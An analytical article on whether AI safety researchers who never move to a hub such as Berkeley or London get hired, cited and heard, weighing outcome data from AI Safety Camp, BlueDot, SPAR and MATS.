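# Career and influence outcomes of AI safety researchers who never move to a research hub

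## What it means to stay outside a hub, and which outcomes can be compared

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. Most of these people work in a handful of cities, including Berkeley, San Francisco and London, so newcomers who live elsewhere soon have to decide whether to move.

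Many AI safety researchers never move to a research hub. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that someone in mid-career with an established life in one city cannot move the way a recent graduate can, yet many jobs in the field require relocation or strongly favour it. People in that position want to know whether employers hire those who stay as readily as those who move, whether other researchers cite them as much, and whether the people who set the field's direction listen to them.

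A hub here is a city where many AI safety employers, funders and researchers share offices and social circles. The Berkeley and San Francisco area and London both qualify. Some lists include more places, which changes who counts as having stayed outside a hub.

### Why the work gathers in Berkeley and London

The Bay Area had AI companies, universities and donors before it had much of a safety community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, began in Georgia and later moved west to be nearer its funders. This history doesn't explain why the safety offices ended up in Berkeley when so many AI companies are across the bay in San Francisco. *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* reports that Austin asked the leaders of several Berkeley organisations and got no good answer from any of them. Austin then started Mox, a shared office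 in San Francisco.

Shared offices do much to hold the community together. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, and hundreds more come for shorter visits each year, according to its job advertisement *Director of Site Services*. The weekly figure is the centre's own and counts everyone who comes in, so it cannot be compared with the 1,100 full-time equivalents above. Constellation also argues in the advertisement that an office that stays open lets trust and collaboration build up over time, whereas a conference ends after a few days. In December 2026 Constellation was still running the centre, under an interim chief executive, and its staff were supporting the Astra Fellowship and fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

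Berkeley also has FAR Labs, a co-working space that opened downtown in March 2023 and soon had about 30 members, most of them from four organisations, according to FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. It was still taking members and visitors in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, also has its office in the city, and technical staff work there three to five days a week, according to its *Security Engineer* advertisement.

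London's AI hub grew around DeepMind. The company began there in 2010, Google later bought it, and start-ups and research groups formed nearby, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of a feature in *Nature*. In 2023 the British government added the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that it has roughly 100 employees in a building on Parliament Square. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the Institute poaching staff from DeepMind and other leading labs. One of the plainer reasons employers cluster is that researchers can move between employers in the same city without relocating.

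The minister for AI confirmed in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the Institute was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI are also growing in London. Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base* reported that each employed about 200 people there in April 2026, when Anthropic announced an office with room for 800 and OpenAI announced one with room for more than 500, both close to DeepMind in the King's Cross area. Many of those jobs will have nothing to do with safety.

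The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is London's counterpart to Constellation. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues) dates its opening to September 2023 and lists among its first occupants Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the training programmes ARENA and BlueDot Impact. Philanthropy pays for much of LISA's work. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of £1,268,000 for its general costs (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). At the end of May 2026 LISA was advertising talks and hackathons at its office.

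### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A remote researcher does AI safety research while living outside a hub, with or without an employer. An independent researcher has no employer, relies on grants or savings, and may well live in a hub such as Berkeley. Discussions of people outside the big employers tend to use the two terms interchangeably.

A remote employee has a salary, a manager and an institution, but most of their colleagues are somewhere else, so they miss the lunches and chance meetings. When they publish, the affiliation they list on the paper may well be an organisation in a hub.

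Some researchers live in a hub but work independently, without an employer. LISA houses many individual researchers alongside its organisations, and those who are independent may sit a few desks from people who have an employer. Counting them as remote would mix the effect of lacking an employer with the effect of distance.

Academics who live outside the hubs also count as remote, though few of them would use the word. FAR AI's page *Programs* lists safety grants to researchers at ETH Zurich, the University of Maryland and the University of California, Santa Barbara. These academics already have an employer, colleagues on site and often students. How well they do depends heavily on their university, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of somebody working alone in the same town.

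The remaining case is someone who visits a hub for a fellowship and then goes home. A fellowship is a fixed-term research programme, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer works under a mentor. The standard example is MATS, a selective fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its Winter 2027 programme lasts twelve weeks, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week plus travel, housing and office space. Mentors can agree to remote participation case by case, though MATS discourages it when fellows can attend in person. Some fellows then get an extension of six or twelve months, which they can spend in a hub or, if their mentor endorses it, at home. Someone could therefore be a MATS fellow for well over a year but live in Berkeley for less than three months.

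Movers are researchers who start outside a hub and relocate to one during the period under study. Stayers also start outside a hub but do not relocate to one in that period. A researcher who grew up in London and never relocated is neither, because that case provides no evidence about the effects of distance. Whether someone who starts outside a hub is a mover or a stayer depends on what counts as relocating.

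| Situation | Lives outside a hub | Stayer, if moving means changing home | Stayer, if twelve weeks in a hub counts as moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote employee | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless work visits add up |
| Independent researcher living in a hub | No | No | No |
| Academic in another city | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a sabbatical took them to one |
| Fellowship visitor who goes home | Yes | Yes | No |

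The table assumes that the remote employee and the academic have not lived in a hub earlier in the period, but some have. A researcher who spends three years in Berkeley and then returns home to Warsaw is remote today but still counts as a mover, and keeps the acquaintances made in Berkeley.

Visits to hubs vary so much in length that any cut-off based on duration looks arbitrary. FAR Labs hosts visitors free for up to four weeks. Constellation has a visiting fellowship of three to six months for people who already do safety research full time. The MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April, a little short of three calendar months, so a twelve-week cut-off would count all of its in-person fellows as movers and a three-month cut-off would count none. It is better to count only people who change their home, because that is what people mean when they ask whether they have to move. But this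 rule puts a fellow who has met a dozen possible employers in the same group as someone who has met none, and a careful study would count those two separately.

Who counts as a stayer also depends on which cities count as hubs. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Oxford and Washington alongside San Francisco, Berkeley and London, and puts Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge a tier below. MATS treats Washington as one of its hubs for the extension. Under the two-hub definition, a policy researcher who leaves Ohio for a think tank in Washington is a stayer, despite moving for an AI safety job.

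Company offices also make it harder to define who has stayed outside a hub. *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge* (Petersen, 2026) describes the company's growth in Massachusetts. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), published a month later, covers a new office in Singapore and an agreement with the government there on safety and model evaluation. A safety researcher in either place would count as remote and as a stayer, despite working in an office with many colleagues.

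### Hired, cited and heard

Being hired is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure. One workable measure is the share of people who hold a paid research post in AI safety at a fixed date, such as two years after they first applied to a programme. A fellowship stipend should not count as a post because it runs out after a few months. Grants to independent researchers are harder to classify because they pay for the same work, perhaps for a year or more, and some people prefer them to a job. The cleanest solution is to count grants separately.

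Raw citation totals are hard to compare because they mostly reflect how long a paper has been out and how crowded its topic is. A fairer score is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers from the same year on the same topic. A paper with 30 citations, where comparable papers average 20, scores 1.5. A researcher's score is the mean over all their papers, but one famous paper can raise the mean a lot, so it helps to look at the median too. A good deal of AI safety writing appears only as forum posts, which barely register in citation databases.

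Being heard means having some say in what the field works on and what it tells the outside world. A researcher could do this by contributing to an influential report, mentoring, or helping to write a research agenda. One way to measure it is to check whether, within three years, the person was named as a contributor to a major AI safety report or as a mentor for a selective fellowship. These lists are public, but they miss much of the influence people have. For instance, Constellation runs a Senior Briefings Program that brings in senior decision-makers to learn about risks from AI. Anyone who talks to them there is being heard directly, but a list of report authors won't show it.

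A researcher can do well on one of the three outcomes and poorly on another. An academic in Zurich may have excellent citation scores but no part in setting anyone's agenda, and a company employee may advise ministers without publishing anything.

### The comparison the question needs

Suppose a fellowship recorded everyone who reached its final round in one month, before any of them had moved. The record would include each person's education, publications, savings, family ties, right to work abroad and home city. Over the next year, some would move to a hub and others with similar records would not. Three years after that month, someone would check the jobs, citations and influence of everyone in the group, including those who had left the field.

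Choosing similar people at the same starting point avoids comparing experienced researchers who moved with beginners who stayed, or the reverse. A common clock is needed because it is easy to count a mover's time from arrival, and many people arrive only once they have a job, often because getting hired was the reason for the move. This problem is known as selection on the outcome. Following everyone keeps people who gave up in the figures. No published study of AI safety careers appears to have done all this. The existing evidence is mostly surveys and public records, and interpreting it requires three terms from statistics.

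A survey's response rate is the share of people asked who answered. If 200 alumni receive a questionnaire and 80 return it, the rate is 40%. If alumni with good jobs are more likely to reply, the results will make the programme's outcomes look better than they are.

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the programme or the move. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from similar people. Suppose 60 of 100 movers find research posts, compared with 40 of 100 stayers. If 55 of those movers would have found posts from home, moving added 5 percentage points, and the other 15 points of the gap reflect differences between the groups that existed before the move.

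A confounder is a factor that affects both whether someone moves and how well they do. Ability is the obvious candidate, and savings are another. Savings let a person pay Berkeley rents while looking for work, but would also let them spend six unpaid months finishing a paper if they stayed home.

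## What became of people who entered through online programmes

Online programmes are a natural place to look for researchers who never moved, because participants don't have to leave home. AI Safety Camp, BlueDot's alignment course and SPAR have together admitted well over a thousand people, and there are some records of what they did next. But people who already live in a hub such as Berkeley can also join online, so a programme's results are only evidence about the effects of distance if the organisers also recorded where participants lived.

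### AI Safety Camp's online years

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work part-time on a research project. In January 2024 Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of the camp by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and say two of Arb's founders are alumni, so Arb had some reason to judge the camp favourably. The assessment shows enough of its working for readers to check the calculations.

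The most useful part of the assessment covers 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Arb chose these camps because enough time had passed for careers to develop, and because all three ran online, so differences between venues could not affect the results. Arb looked up what each person had published before and after the camp, and found that 21 of them (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before it and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-up work on it.

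Arb treats 21 as the optimistic answer, since it includes anyone who would have published without the camp, as some surely would. A doctoral student in machine learning who attended a camp and published a first paper the next year would count, even if the paper had nothing to do with safety. So Arb removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9%, whose careers plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

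Research experience is a rough proxy for whether someone would have entered AI safety without the camp. The count could exclude a physicist who had never considered AI safety before the camp, but would include a student with no research experience who had chosen the field years earlier. Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed its help, but it had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Its test is also a poor measure of employment, because one publication is enough to pass and a policy job without publications is not.

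Arb estimates, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants in future camps would become researchers who otherwise would not have. With 8 successes among 101 people, chance alone produces a 70% range of about 5% to 11%, so Arb's range includes almost no allowance for mistakes in judging who counted as a success.

Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, not just the three it tracked, and received 24 answers. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Those four were 16.7% of the people who answered and 1.6% of the 249 who had attended a camp.

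The gap between 16.7% and 1.6% comes entirely from assumptions about the 225 people who didn't reply. The 16.7% figure is right if the camp was pivotal for them as often as for those who replied, and the 1.6% figure is right if it was pivotal for none of them. Neither is likely. Arb thinks 16.7% is too high because people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to fill in its questionnaire, but it would be odd if everyone who owed their career to the camp had replied. If the rate among non-respondents was half the rate among respondents, the overall figure would be about 9%. That is close to the 7.9% from the publication records, but with a response rate of just under 10%, many other figures are possible.

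Arb's assessment contains two errors, neither of which matters much to its conclusions. It puts the number of respondents who called the camp pivotal at four in one place and five in another; with five, the two percentages would be 20.8% and 2.0%. It also gives the share of tracked participants with some publication in AI or AI safety as 48.5%, but 48 of 101 is 47.5%.

Arb's estimate of the camp's cost per new researcher depends heavily on which conversion rate is right. The organisers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The smaller budget comes to $6,000 per new researcher at a 10% conversion rate, and the larger one comes to $60,000 at 5%. Arb's summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. The camp would no longer look cheap at the survey's rate of 1.6%, because the same budgets would come to $37,500 and $187,500 per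 new researcher.

The survey asked about personal contacts, which people outside the hubs find harder to make. The median respondent had interacted with five other participants since the camp and would feel comfortable contacting five. Several gave figures of ten or more. Of the 20 people who answered a question about applications, 14 had listed their camp work on one, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting grants and safety jobs. A few respondents named organisations that grew out of collaborations with people from the camp, including Apollo Research and AI Standards Lab. These answers cover all the camps, so they can't show whether the online camps produced as many friendships as the others.

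AI Safety Camp has since grown, and planned its eleventh edition for more than 150 people working on 40 projects. By then, its organisers estimated that camp projects had gone on to win $1.4 million in outside grants, compared with Arb's earlier figure of roughly $600,000.

Arb did not report where any of the 101 participants lived when they joined or afterwards, so anywhere from none to all eight of the people who plausibly changed career could have moved to London within a year.

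### Where the named alumni went

Arb reproduces the camp organisers' list of jobs taken by alumni of all the camps. Excluding internships and scholarships, the list has about 36 jobs, contracts and founding roles. Six are at Apollo Research in London (two founders and four employees), more than at any other organisation. The list also includes EleutherAI, a research group that works mostly online and has no hub office. The organisers list employers but not cities.

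Arb also names several alumni, and a few can be traced further through their public professional pages. Arb considers one of them, Fabien Roger, representative of the eight. According to Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, he joined its staff in early 2023 after a master's degree at École Polytechnique in France. While studying there, he researched interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He has since left Redwood for Anthropic, according to MATS's page *Fabien Roger*. Both organisations are headquartered in the Bay Area, but neither page gives the city he works from, and Anthropic has offices in several other cities, including London.

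Arb thought Alex Mallen had the most impact of the eight. In January 2024 he was at EleutherAI, and a copy of his GitHub profile from that May gives his location as Seattle and shows two EleutherAI projects on whether language models' answers match their internal knowledge. If the profile was up to date, he was contributing to safety research from outside a hub, for an organisation that didn't need him to move to one. This is weak evidence, because people enter their own location on GitHub and often forget to update it, but Seattle is the only city found for any of these alumni. Mallen now works at Redwood as well, according to MATS's *Alex Mallen*, which doesn't give a location.

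Alex Mallen's case also casts some doubt on how Arb chose the eight. In a late 2021 message on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Alex Mallen*, he introduced himself as a second-year computer science student at the University of Washington. He had discovered effective altruism, a movement that has brought many people into AI safety, only that summer. He was already doing machine learning research with the university's applied mathematics department, and he thought his most likely career was research in AI or brain-computer interfaces. Of the three online camps, only the sixth, in 2022, was still to come, so he probably wrote this before attending. If so, he already had the kind of research experience that Arb meant to screen out and was already considering a career in AI.

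Lucius Bushnaq's case comes from the survey rather than the tracking. Among respondents who called the camp pivotal, Arb picked him out as having the most impact. He was then a research scientist at Apollo. *Lucius Bushnaq*, his profile on the same forum, mentions a doctorate in physics and includes a comment that MATS could not have replaced the spring 2022 camp for him. Under Arb's stricter test, a background like his might have excluded him from the eight, but this can't be checked because Arb does not name them all.

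Bushnaq's later publications show that an affiliation is weak evidence of where someone lives. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed him and Lee Sharkey under Apollo in January 2025. By June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) listed email addresses for all three at Goodfire, an interpretability company headquartered in San Francisco. Braun describes himself as based in London in *About me*, a page from his time as Apollo's lead engineer. From the papers alone, all three appear to have left a London organisation for a Californian one, but it may be that none of them moved house. No page gives Bushnaq's city at either employer.

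He was still at Goodfire in April 2026, when *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) listed him first among its eight authors. The paper presents a way of splitting a small language model's weights into parts that people can understand. Linda Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp, is also an author, but her listed affiliation, "Independent", does not show where she was based.

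Michael Pokorny was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Arb is the only source for this, and it thinks the camp probably played a smaller part in his career than in the others'. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and advertises safety research jobs there, such as *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. Pokorny's job was therefore most likely in San Francisco, though this isn't certain.

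| Alumnus | Background | Employers since the camp | Employer's main location | Where he lived while employed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabien Roger | Master's degree in France | Redwood Research, then Anthropic | Berkeley; San Francisco | Not published |
| Alex Mallen | Undergraduate at the University of Washington | EleutherAI, then Redwood Research | Mostly online; Berkeley | Seattle, by his own profile, in May 2024; not published since |
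| Lucius Bushnaq | Doctorate in physics | Apollo Research, then Goodfire | London; San Francisco | Not published |
| Michael Pokorny | Software engineer at Google | OpenAI | San Francisco | Not published |

All four men went on to work for an organisation with its headquarters in a hub, but this doesn't show that most alumni do. Arb named people to show how good the camp's results could be, and these four were worth naming largely because they had jobs at well-known employers, so the examples were partly selected on the outcome.

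Arb's other example supports the opposite conclusion. Arb describes Gavin Leech, one of its co-founders, as typical of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. In January 2024 he was studying for a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol, which is a couple of hours from London and isn't on any list of hubs. Arb doesn't report whether he lived in Bristol.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot, which runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety, has followed up a larger group, made up of everyone it admitted in 2022 to the second run of its online alignment course. Participants worked through a reading list and discussed it in groups with a facilitator. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and the course cost about £440 per student to run.

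BlueDot's staff judged from application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans, that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted. For the later count, they checked each person's LinkedIn page, personal website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the group, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

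The rise from 18 people to 123 compares counts made with different methods. The first relies on what people wrote in their applications, and the second on anything staff could find about them online, plus a survey whose response rate BlueDot does not give. Staff, who would like their course to have worked, also had to use a lot of judgement when looking for signs of motivation. Two people might disagree, for example, about whether to count an engineer at an AI company who blogs about safety at weekends.

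*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field gained about 700 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, which allows a rough check of BlueDot's figure. If BlueDot is right, one run of one course supplied 105 of them, or 15%, with more than a year of that period still to go. This is possible, since the course was a common first step for newcomers at the time. The share could also be this high because BlueDot used a looser definition of working on AI safety than the field estimates did.

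The group of 342 is also hard to interpret because it consists of people who received an offer. BlueDot says that in 2022 it had little idea who was attending the sessions or doing the reading. Some of the 123 may have accepted a place, skipped most of the discussions and entered AI safety by another route, and they would still be counted as alumni.

BlueDot claims credit for only part of this change. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some plan for getting there. BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Even all 20 would be only 5.8% of the people admitted, which is not far from Arb's 7.9% for AI Safety Camp. Both figures depend on someone's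 judgement about what participants would otherwise have done, so their similarity is weak evidence. Still, they suggest that the headline figure of 36% overstates the course's effect several times over.

The 108 applicants who received no offer could have served as a comparison group. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would still have been useful to know how many of them were working in the field by 2024. If a quarter were, much of the rise among those admitted would probably have happened without the course.

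BlueDot reports no locations, so readers can't tell how many of the 123 lived in London or the Bay Area in 2022 or in 2024, or how many worked from somewhere else.

### SPAR's size and what is known of its mentees

SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month research projects, is now remote, but it began in a hub. BASIS, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first round in spring 2023 with 38 participants. The group reported that mentors accepted 17 of the 34 applicants from Berkeley (50%) and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere (34%).

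BASIS attributes part of the difference to mentors receiving the Berkeley applications first, which gave those students an advantage. With fewer than a hundred applicants, a gap of this size could also be due to chance. An outside applicant might also have been a student at Stanford, less than an hour's drive away. The figures are therefore poor evidence that mentors preferred people nearby, but they show how easily a programme can favour locals unintentionally. The organisers planned equal deadlines for the next round.

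Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024, later took over SPAR and expanded it quickly. The autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees in 55 countries, working on 80 projects. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised more than 130 projects for the spring round. Most required 5 to 20 hours a week, and none required a move. Mentors came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so mentees could work remotely for three months with someone from a London or Bay Area employer.

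Places have become much harder to get. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. If it accepts around 600, about one applicant in ten will get in, compared with two in five in the first round. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weak, so the odds for a strong candidate won't have fallen as far.

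Kairos's count of 309 mentees in 55 countries is the best evidence any of these programmes offers on where participants live. That averages between five and six mentees per country, but Kairos gives no breakdown, so most could have been in the United States and Britain, with one or two in each of the other countries. The count also covers only where mentees were during the programme, not where they went next.

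Living far away can still be a disadvantage in an online programme. SPAR ends with a virtual demo day where mentees present their work, and in May 2025 this included a career fair with METR, Constellation and other employers. SPAR scheduled the event for 10 am to 2.30 pm Pacific time, which is evening in London but 10.30 pm to 3 am in Delhi.

SPAR's publicity makes several claims about what happens to mentees. Kairos advertises that SPAR research has appeared at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, been covered by *Time* magazine, and led to full-time job offers. Covarrubias and Topaz also mention prizes and lasting collaborations with mentors. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* claims that most projects lead to published papers or preprints co-authored by mentees.

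None of these claims comes with a count. "Full-time job offers" would be accurate even if only two people out of a thousand had received one. The claim about papers is more specific, but a preprint can be posted without peer review, and a project with five mentees counts as a success for all of them even if one person did most of the work. A list of achievements also doesn't show what the same people would have achieved without SPAR, which admits mentees selectively, some of them with previous research experience.

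In the summer of 2026, Kairos published a partial follow-up that identified about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after going through one of its programmes. Staff had an AI agent use records of past participants to search for those now working in the field, then checked each case by hand. They counted only people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety or policy, which they describe as a fairly high bar. The search also misses people with little online presence, so 80 is more likely too low than too high.

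The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programmes together, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of remote work. Besides SPAR, these programmes include a fellowship for organisers of university groups, a residency run with Constellation, and a series of in-person workshops. Kairos doesn't give a figure for SPAR alone or say where the 80 people live. Kairos's *Head of SPAR*, a job advertisement from the same year, puts the number of people trained across these programmes at more than 1,000, which would make the rate about 8% or less. That is similar to Arb's figure for AI Safety Camp, but Kairos counted people with jobs, while Arb counted people who published and might not have done so otherwise.

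Many SPAR mentees had also finished only months before the count. This may matter less than it used to, because Kairos now expects its most promising participants to start having an impact within five to nine months, where it once expected one to three years. The change is partly due to more of them leaving university or well-paid jobs to switch fields. If the new estimate is right, a follow-up one year after a round would capture most of the people who switch quickly. No such follow-up of SPAR's mentees has appeared.

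### Getting in from a distance, and staying there

Two of the four alumni in the table are known to have been outside the hubs at around the time they entered the field. Roger was studying in France, and Mallen was in Seattle. Both became researchers at a respected Berkeley organisation. Their cases show that someone can start in AI safety without first moving to a hub, but not how often this happens. According to Arb and BlueDot, perhaps one in fifteen online participants enters the field who otherwise would not have. It is not known how many of these people started outside a hub.

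Staying remote is a separate achievement from entering the field. It requires finding a job or a series of grants, continuing to publish and keeping other people's attention for years while living outside a hub. None of the three programmes has reported whether any of its participants did this. The programmes count a participant who gets a job in the field as a success and stop following them, although employers often ask people to move at that point. Mallen's time at EleutherAI is the closest to a documented example of safety research from outside a hub, and it ended with a job at an organisation in Berkeley. Whether he moved there isn't public, so he can't be classed as a mover or a stayer.

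Knowing where BlueDot's 123 alumni live would help, but it would not show whether or when they moved. If, say, 80 of them were in London or the Bay Area, some would have lived there all along, and others might have moved only after getting the job. To compare movers with stayers, BlueDot would also need the locations of the 219 people who were not working in the field by 2024.

Kairos, which runs the largest of these remote programmes, doubts that remote contact is the best way to get people into full-time work. It now considers short in-person workshops the most effective method it knows for people who have already had an introduction to AI safety, though it has published no figures to support this. It expected to hold six workshops between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people. Since a workshop lasts only days, if Kairos is right, someone outside a hub may need to meet people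 in person at some point but not to live near them.

Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants who have agreed to be in it. The database is mainly meant to help employers find candidates, but Kairos also hopes to use it to track what programmes achieve. If it included each person's home city when they applied and again two years later, Kairos could track people who moved and people who stayed across several programmes at once, including those who never found a job. Kairos has not announced plans to record the city at either point.

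## What MATS alumni surveys say about people who spent time in a hub

MATS alumni are the best-documented group of people who entered AI safety through a hub. MATS has surveyed them more than once about what they did next. It had trained more than 527 researchers by the summer of 2026, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Nearly all of them have lived in a hub for a few months, so their careers can't show what happens to people who never go. Their careers could show what happens to people who visit a hub and then leave, but MATS doesn't report where its alumni live.

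### How many alumni stay in the field

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or about 56 people. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

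The 46% response rate implies that MATS surveyed about 157 people and about 85 didn't reply. The true share in the field could therefore range from 36% (56 of 157), if none of those 85 were in it, to 90%, if all of them were, though both extremes are unlikely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as people who did, the share would be about 57%.

Other counts point to the upper part of this range. In the comments under its report, MATS said it was separately working out where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information. MATS later stated, when inviting applications for its ninth programme, that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* finds a similar share across nine fellowships, though its author calls the result directional. A generous definition of safety work would raise any of these numbers.

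Over a third of the people counted in the 78% were independent researchers, so it is also not a hiring rate. Of all respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That is at most 25 people, or about a third of respondents. Some of the others may have found jobs without formally applying, and several were doing doctorates.

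MATS's report doesn't give respondents' locations, but a few respondents named their employer or university when describing their work, including Oxford, Imperial College London and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. One respondent had spent years applying for every AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful to live on. They didn't say what the constraints were, though an obvious possibility is that they couldn't move.

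MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026. MATS (2026) probably produced it, because it uses application records and mentors' evaluations that outsiders would be unlikely to have, and it recommends changes to the next selection round. The website gives no response rate, but MATS had trained more than 450 people by around the time of the survey, so if it wrote to all of them, at most about 27% replied. According to the website, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

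The employment figures from this survey are not usable. The main table covers 106 respondents, those from the fourth cohort onwards. Its rows add up to about 101 people at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could reasonably count as both, but it is hard to believe that four in five respondents worked at frontier labs, because MATS's own lists of alumni employers include many non-profits and government bodies. The analysis counts a blank answer as "no", so it may have counted any written answer as "yes", though this is a guess.

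The website's written summary leaves the problem unresolved, because it gives the share of alumni at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The table's other columns look more believable. About 68 of the 106 respondents (64%) reported a publication since MATS, 35 (33%) had a paper at a leading conference, and 49 (46%) had received funding.

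### The 2024 extension in London, Berkeley and elsewhere

MATS's extension comes closest to a comparison between places, because fellows who have finished the same programme continue their research from different cities. MATS reports that it accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured independent funding. About 16 worked from LISA's office in London, 4 from FAR Labs in Berkeley, and 16 remotely.

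All 36 had access to a research manager, a staff member who helps fellows plan projects and deal with problems. They had also passed the same selection process and come from the same ten-week programme. Separate results for the London and remote groups would therefore have been much better evidence about the effect of distance than a comparison between programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, but MATS doesn't break down any outcome by location.

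MATS reports that about 75% of the whole group published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear. One passage gives 57% of the whole cohort, and another gives 57% of those who had published something, which would be 43% of the cohort.

The career results come from 18 people who answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working on AI safety full time. Six were doing independent research, four were doing doctorates, and one had co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research. According to MATS's summary, only one was working at an existing technical safety organisation. Three had no paid position.

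Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person did get a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. These fellows had spent months in Berkeley, and many had then spent months in London, so time in a hub did not guarantee a job there. Five months is also a short time to find one.

MATS could not have learned much from its surveys about how location affected fellows' careers. Sixteen people answered the survey at the end of the extension, and most of them were at LISA. MATS doesn't say where the 18 people in the follow-up had worked. Even if everyone had replied, there were only 16 remote fellows and 20 in offices, so the share working full time on safety would have had to differ by about 32 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

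Some remote fellows may have worked in a hub, since MATS mentions that some had access to Berkeley offices such as FAR Labs and Constellation. In London, 17% of the fellows who had signed up for LISA spent little or no time there. A comparison based on these labels would therefore understate any effect of working in a hub office.

Remote fellows mostly cited visas and personal circumstances as their reasons for working remotely. According to MATS, a visitor can get a visa to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while the United States typically limits visits to three. Visas are also a problem for applicants to the main programme. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, offers London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. Some fellows who already lived in the United States chose to work remotely because they preferred to live somewhere other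 than Berkeley.

Fellows who work remotely because of visa problems would be useful for measuring the effect of distance, since visas depend more on nationality than on talent. But a fellow who can't stay in Berkeley for an extension will also find it hard to take a job there. If remote fellows were employed less often, immigration law could explain much of the difference, even if working away from an office had not hurt them.

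Some fellows said they felt more isolated during the extension than in the main programme. They suggested regular group discussions and more technical exchange within the cohort, especially for those working remotely. Former fellows advised anyone planning a remote extension to choose their location carefully and at least visit London or Berkeley.

Between 30% and 50% of respondents to the survey at the end of the extension raised concerns about visas or geography. They mentioned the shortage of opportunities outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and the lack of local research communities and remote work in places such as India. Most respondents had been working from London, so being in one hub evidently didn't stop some of them from worrying about access to the Bay Area.

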